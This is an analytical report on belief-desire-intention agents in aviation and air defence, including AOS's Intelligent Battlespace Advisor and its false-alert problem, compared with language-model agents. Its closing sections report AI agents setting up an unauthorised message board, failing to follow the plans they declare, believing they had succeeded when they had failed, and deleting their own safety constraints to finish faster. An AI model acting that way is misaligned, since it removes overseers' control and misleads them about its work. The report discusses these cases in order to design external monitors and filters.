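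Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, reviewed the safety requirements and gave opinions on which technologies might help meet them. Costello and Xu (2020), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, wrote that there was still no clear path for certifying a vehicle to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots. Flight clearances for uncrewed aircraft required a qualified operator who could make decisions and bear ultimate responsibility. Costello and Xu's proposal, which they called preliminary, covered only the choice of a landing site.

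The requirement for an operator limits what a proof can achieve, because even a perfect proof would not settle who should take responsibility after an accident. A regulator would have to decide whether that should be the manufacturer, the company operating the aircraft or a person supervising several aircraft at once.

A regulator could also examine an agent much as it examines a pilot. Winikoff and Cranefield pointed out that nobody can guarantee how a pilot or surgeon will behave in every situation, so society manages the risk with training, examinations and safeguards such as a co-pilot. The comparison supports putting safeguards around an agent, but it is less convincing as a case for relying on an examination. An examiner who watches a pilot land well in several winds can reasonably expect another good landing, because the pilot's skill carries over to similar conditions. A BDI agent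 could pass the same tests and then fail in a similar wind because it reached an untested combination of plans.

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues set out a roadmap towards regulatory guidelines, with case studies from seven fields and challenges for researchers, engineers and regulators. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed systems that could certify themselves. Self-certification could help when a machine's condition changes during a mission, for instance if a robot loses a wheel and its original proof no longer applies. A regulator would have to approve the software that issues the new certificate and decide in advance what evidence that software may accept.

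All of these accounts come from researchers, so they show what researchers hope regulators will accept, but not how much weight a regulator would give to a proof about a BDI agent.

Hazardous sites are a promising place to use verified agents because people cannot easily go in to correct a robot's mistakes. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a BDI agent for a robot's high-level decisions, partly because AJPF can check the code the robot will run without slowing it down. It also suggests translating the properties being checked into ordinary language so that people without formal training can compare them with the system's requirements. This would help with a weakness of model checking, because a site operator may notice a requirement that the programmers overlooked.

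One example property it gives is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A robot with a faulty positioning system could satisfy this property while in the wrong room. For an inspection robot, the operator would also need independent evidence, such as camera images or radiation readings, that the robot had inspected the right equipment.

It is unclear whether any BDI agent verified in this way has entered regular service. The aircraft study was a proof of concept, and the 2026 architecture is a design with an example of what engineers could verify. However, a verified agent in a nuclear plant or on a military aircraft might receive little publicity.

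## Air-defence alerts and agents built on language models, 2018 to 2026

Agent Oriented Software (AOS), which developed JACK, proposed that operators should inspect an agent's reasoning and change it when they disagreed. This was meant to assure people that the agent's decisions were sound without proving properties of the program.

The software for this is C-BDI, a C++ successor to JACK. Levick (2023) reports in an *Australian Defence Magazine* article, reprinted by AOS, that AOS developed it while working with Australia's defence scientists and the British Ministry of Defence. Experts can follow an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions as it runs, and a query engine helps explain its reasoning. C-BDI has not fully replaced JACK, since AOS's *Software Agent Platforms* still lists both.

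AOS used C-BDI for the Intelligent Battlespace Advisor (IBA), which helps air-defence staff find suspicious aircraft and ships. IBA assigns an agent to each track (an object that sensors are following), much as OASIS had an agent for each arriving aircraft.

Defence Connect's *Using AI to enhance air and missile defence* describes two modules. The Surveillance Advisor checks each track against databases and live information. It alerts the operator to anything unusual, such as a sudden descent by an airliner on its normal route, and attaches a summary of its findings. The Response Advisor, which AOS had yet to develop, would suggest an intruder's possible intent and list feasible responses. The air battle managers, who direct the defending aircraft, would choose the response.

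### A flight that is half an hour early

Andrew Lucas, AOS's managing director, gave Levick the example of a flight running 30 minutes ahead of its flight plan. A system that only matched patterns would probably flag it, because such an early flight is unusual. IBA would find that the aircraft had a 100-knot tailwind and raise no alert.

The figures fit a flight of about 1,240 nautical miles. In still air, an airliner with an airspeed of 450 knots covers that distance in 2 hours 45 minutes. A 100-knot tailwind raises its ground speed to 550 knots and cuts the time to 2 hours 15 minutes.

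The agent also has to rule out a pilot who is flying faster than planned. IBA receives the airspeeds and ground speeds of civil aircraft and uses them to model the wind. A tailwind would explain the early arrival of an aircraft with an airspeed of 450 knots and a ground speed of 550, but not if its airspeed were also 550. An aircraft could report a false airspeed, but reports from others nearby would help reveal the real wind. The wind model in OASIS, which Lucas helped build, compared aircraft in the same way.

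IBA's own plans do not appear to be public, but a plan for this case might look like this:

- Triggering event: a track is more than 15 minutes ahead of its flight plan.
- Condition: the wind does not account for the difference.
- Body: alert the operator and show the calculation.

In practice, flight plans normally allow for the forecast wind, so the tailwind would have to be about 100 knots stronger than forecast to produce this result. A flight may also be early because it left early or took a shorter route, and each of those explanations needs its own check.

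Lucas's example also supports using wind data more than it supports using BDI agents. A conventional program could do the same subtraction, and a machine-learning system could take wind as an input. One advantage of the BDI version may be that an operator can find and read the condition about wind.

### Why nuisance alerts matter

Levick quotes an operator who had used earlier decision-support systems: "they generate nuisance alerts, and we can't switch them off". The problem is severe in air defence because real threats are rare.

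Suppose a system follows 3,000 harmless tracks a day and wrongly flags one in a hundred. It produces 30 false alerts a day, or 900 a month. If one real threat appears each month and the system detects it, only one alert in 901 is genuine. Operators who have dismissed hundreds of alerts may dismiss that one too. Cutting the error rate to one in a thousand still leaves 90 false alerts for each real threat.

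A system can therefore judge 99 percent of harmless tracks correctly and still lose its operators' trust. For the same reason, overall accuracy would be a poor measure of IBA's reliability. A buyer needs to know the number of false alerts per shift and the share of real threats that the system misses.

AOS claims that IBA can significantly reduce false alerts, but it has published no figures for either.

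### Tracing an alert to a plan

IBA displays its plans as diagrams. If it raises an unwanted alert during a trial, battle managers and system analysts can trace its reasoning through the diagram, find the cause, agree on a change and make it. They can also ask why IBA did not flag a track, which might be because of the 100-knot tailwind.

*30 Years of Engineering Multi-Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2025), a lecture on what older agent research can offer today's AI agents, includes a small example of this kind of tracing. A simulated agent that collects coloured blocks picks up one blue block, then goes to a second and fails to pick it up. The programmer can use the debugger to find out why the agent tried. The debugger shows that the agent had the goal of delivering a block and that its plan's condition was true: the second block was blue, blue was the next colour needed, and the agent was not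 holding that block.

The answer points to the mistake. The condition checks only that the agent is not holding the second block, when it should check that the agent is not holding any block. An air battle manager could use the same method to find that an alert about an early flight came from a plan with no condition about wind.

One plan may not contain the whole explanation for an alert, however. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* points out that the usual plan format makes it hard to include reactions to events that happen while the plan is running, so programmers have to put those reactions in separate plans. For instance, one plan might follow an airliner to its destination while another responds if the airliner leaves its route. Someone who traces an alert to the second plan may not see how it depends on the first. The paper proposes a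 plan format that keeps the reactions together with the goal they serve.

Changing a plan can also make the system miss threats, and tracing does not remove that risk. Operators see every nuisance alert but may never learn about a threat the system failed to flag, so their complaints will tend to lead to changes that reduce alerts. If they decide that a strong tailwind is enough to explain any early flight, the system will also fail to flag a hostile aircraft in the same wind unless another plan detects it. After each change, analysts would need to replay recorded traffic with simulated intruders added and count both missed threats and false alerts.

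### The Australian battle-management bid

In 2018, AOS demonstrated the Surveillance Advisor to two Air Force wings at Williamtown and to Air Force Headquarters. The Air Force had sponsored the work, with money from the Defence Innovation Hub. The closest thing to an outside assessment comes from an unnamed Defence expert quoted in Defence Connect, who thought such a tool could make surveillance staff much more efficient if AOS developed it "to the level that AOS wish to achieve".

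The same expert liked that IBA did not need past data and could help in situations unlike those on record. This is fair for checks such as comparing a track with its flight plan, which work the first time a situation arises. But IBA can make only the checks that people have written, so a new kind of threat that passes all of them will raise no alert.

No independent trial of IBA has come to light. The best opportunity for one was probably AIR 6500, Australia's project to link the sensors and weapons it uses against aircraft and missiles. ASDNews' *NGC Australia Selected as One of Two Potential Strategic Partners* (2021) names AOS among the companies working with Northrop Grumman Australia, one of the two finalists. Northrop Grumman demonstrated its proposed system to the project office in 2022, according to ASDNews' *NGC Australia Team Demos JABMS Stewardship* (2022). It is unclear whether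 the demonstration included IBA.

The bid lost to Lockheed Martin, which announced its selection by Australia on 28 August 2023, five months after Levick's article appeared (Lockheed Martin, 2023). Australia was choosing between two large teams, so the loss is not evidence that IBA worked badly. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) said that Northrop Grumman would continue to contribute through an industry advisory team, but did not mention AOS or its software.

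Lockheed Martin later built a secure test environment where operators could comment on the design, according to Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin signs Australian air and missile defence system deal*. This would be a good place to count nuisance alerts, but nothing found so far shows that IBA was used there. Stoago's *What does AOS do for the Australian Government?*, an unofficial tally, shows that AOS had $3.4 million in federal contracts in 2021, but only one small software contract in each of the next three years. The tally may be incomplete, and it would not include work that AOS did for a larger contractor.

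The missing figures matter more if staff supervise the software less closely. In AOS's *Using Battlespace Aspect Design To Win*, about a related tool for positioning sensors and weapons, Lucas said that understandable agents help to move the operator "from in-the-loop to on-the-loop". An operator in the loop approves each action, while an operator on the loop watches and steps in if necessary. Explanations help people check decisions, but an operator is on the loop partly because there isn't time to check everything, so the case for the change would have to rest on measured error rates.

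### At sea and in mixed teams

AOS has also proposed C-BDI for teams of uncrewed vehicles. A $1.3 million Defence contract paid for a version that would coordinate sensors on several vehicles despite unreliable communications and cyber attacks. AOS intended to use it first in iWatchdog, a system for protecting air bases. The vehicles would position themselves under human oversight, and people would assess what the sensors found. We found no results from iWatchdog.

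AOS also exhibits Kelpie, a farm vehicle that finds and treats weeds. AOS says all its products are built on C-BDI, so Kelpie probably uses it, although the exhibition notice mentions only machine learning.

Research teams are still working on moving agents from simulation to real vehicles. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) reports a preliminary demonstration with ground vehicles. The prototype needs more work on low-power computers, networks and real-time limits before it can run a fleet.

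The sea trials found for this period use language models (programs that learn from a huge body of text to produce more text), not BDI agents. RINA's *Marine AI looks to give uncrewed vessels a voice* describes a British project to let an uncrewed boat talk to other ships. Experienced mariners were to assess the boat's replies, according to Defense Advancement's *Project Tests Interoperability Between Uncrewed & Conventional Maritime Platforms*.

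*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tested a model that interprets camera images for an autonomous vessel. In a live trial in a Norwegian harbour, five participants practised overriding the vessel. They imagined that they were responsible for ten ferries from a control centre on shore and that one ferry had a problem. A trial with five people in a prepared scenario can show whether the controls make sense, but not how reliably one person could supervise ten ferries through a working day.

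*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* describes an Australian Army project in which robots look for targets and report to soldiers. People decide the order of movement and what to watch first. The paper does not identify the robots' software as BDI.

| System | Grade reached | Authority to act | What was measured | Who measured it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA Surveillance Advisor | Demonstrated in 2018; exact grade not found | Operators; the agents only raised alerts | No false-alert or missed-threat rates found | Not found | AOS joined a losing bid; later use not found |
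| IBA Response Advisor | Planned | Battle managers would choose the response | No results found | Not found | Completion not confirmed |
| iWatchdog | Planned | Vehicles would position themselves under human oversight | No results found | Not found | Not found |
| BDI ground vehicles, 2026 | Preliminary demonstration; exact grade not found | Not found | No results found | Not found | Needs more work before use with real fleets |

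### Steps that nobody wrote

An agent built on a language model works in a loop that resembles that of a belief-desire-intention agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe three steps: plan how to make progress, act with the available tools, and observe the result. Surrounding software turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back, and can stop at set points to ask a person for approval.

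A BDI agent takes its options from a plan library, whereas a language model generates them. In an example from Winikoff's lecture, a BDI agent has the goal of getting home. It can walk if the weather is dry, catch a bus if it is raining, or cycle if it has a bicycle. One wet day it goes to the station, but no bus is due soon, so the bus plan fails. The rain has stopped by then, so the agent walks. If the rain had continued and the agent had no bicycle, it would have run out of plans. A language-model agent might call a taxi or ask a friend for a lift, even though nobody had written either plan, but it might also do something unacceptable, such as taking someone else's bicycle.

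In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) write that traditional agents are controllable but limited, while language models can produce a decision in any situation but sometimes do unexpected and harmful things. For example, a group of language-model agents might set up an unauthorised message board and use it to coordinate.

A BDI agent could create such a board only if its programmers had written a plan for it or given the agent an action broad enough to allow it, such as running any command that another program sent. This restriction is a strong form of control and works even when the agent's beliefs are wrong. The agent can still be unpredictable, because plans that each look safe can combine into a harmful sequence.

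The same limit also prevents a BDI agent from inventing useful procedures. The shuttle's malfunction manual had no suitable procedure for 10 to 20 percent of cases, so people had to devise new tests. A BDI agent with the manual as its plan library could not have helped them, but a language-model agent could at least suggest a test for an engineer to check.

People also correct the two kinds of agent differently. If a BDI agent keeps raising a bad alert, an analyst can find the responsible plan and edit it. A language model has no such plan, so its operators can instead rewrite its instructions, take away a tool or require approval for an action, and then test whether the behaviour has stopped. Removing a tool is as firm a limit as removing a plan if the agent can't get the same result with its remaining tools.

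A language-model agent can explain itself more fluently than a BDI agent, but its explanation may be less useful as evidence. *Large language model-based decision-making for colregs* (2025) presents a system that applies the rules for avoiding collisions at sea and gives a readable reason for each decision. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) warns that a model's stated reason need not reflect the computation behind its answer. A BDI trace records the plan that the interpreter selected, though it does not show whether the beliefs behind the selection were true.

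### How well language models keep to a plan

*Testing the Planning Claims* checked plans from language-model systems against formal descriptions of the tasks. When the systems had to act in the environment instead of planning in advance, every model's success rate fell, and none exceeded 40 percent. The choice of model made more difference than the prompting method or the agent design.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examined a different source of failure, in which an agent produces a good plan but doesn't follow it. Across three sets of tasks, a common type of agent kept to the structure of its declared plan in only 22 to 45 percent of runs. Longer plans were more likely to break down.

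The researchers then used separate programs to enforce the declared structure. The success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 48 to 92 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix, it rose only from 36 to 44 percent. The gain may have been larger on ALFWorld because household tasks break into predictable steps, while a programmer often learns what the fault is only after starting work.

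A program that enforces a plan can improve execution without making the model better at planning, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to about whether the design around the model matters. The household result supports the old BDI idea of commitment. But these agents lack another safeguard of a BDI agent, because no expert has read the plan before the agent carries it out.

In robot tests, speed and false beliefs were also problems. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested several models on two tasks in a simulator. All of them reliably solved the easier task. Claude 4 Sonnet also completed the harder one every time, but it took 30 to 150 seconds per request, which is too slow for a robot that has to react quickly. PRS normally noticed events in well under a second, although it was only looking up plans. Models also sometimes believed they had succeeded when they had failed. This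 problem is more likely to last than the delay, since newer models may be faster. The researchers detected it by comparing each model's belief with the state of the simulator. A robot outside the laboratory would need independent sensors for the same check, as a BDI robot does.

### Combining the two

Several designs are meant to combine a BDI agent's control with a language model's flexibility. They differ mainly in how much of the decision-making they leave to the language model.

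*Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a system that trains helpline counsellors by letting them talk to a simulated child. BDI rules govern the child's state and the course of the conversation, and a language model only helps with the wording. People still had to write the rules but spent less effort preparing possible replies. The researchers concluded that the combination kept control over the teaching while making the conversation more natural. They advised against replacing the BDI part, because language models are not trained to turn what they read into precise beliefs and goals. The result is weak evidence for using the same design on a vehicle, since a strange sentence in a training session does little harm.

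*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which stores beliefs as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to update them and select intentions within the usual BDI cycle. People can read the beliefs easily, but NatBDI no longer selects intentions by simply matching a condition to a stored fact, so an operator could see which intention the agent adopted without being sure why.

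A language model can also write plans for a BDI agent to use later. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys this line of work, among others. Such plans could fill gaps in a plan library, and experts could review them before the agent received them. Like Daimler's team, the experts would find it difficult to judge how each plan would interact with the others, and a model can produce plans much faster than people can review them.

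*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) suggests using an "adoption filter" to decide whether a proposed goal may become an intention, for example after a feasibility test or a person's approval. An "execution monitor" then checks whether the reasons for the intention still hold. If a language model proposed a new route for an uncrewed boat, the filter could reject it if it crossed shallow water, and the monitor could stop the boat if a depth reading contradicted the chart. Both checks work on the proposal itself, so they do not depend on the model's explanation being true.

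These checks fail if the agent can change them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which combined agents rewrote their own goals and code when a plan failed. Some agents deleted their safety constraints to finish faster. The guide reports this second-hand and gives no figure for how often it happened. An ordinary BDI agent cannot do this because its programmers do not give it a plan for editing its own rules. A combined agent's filters and monitors therefore need to be in a separate program that the agent has no permission to alter.
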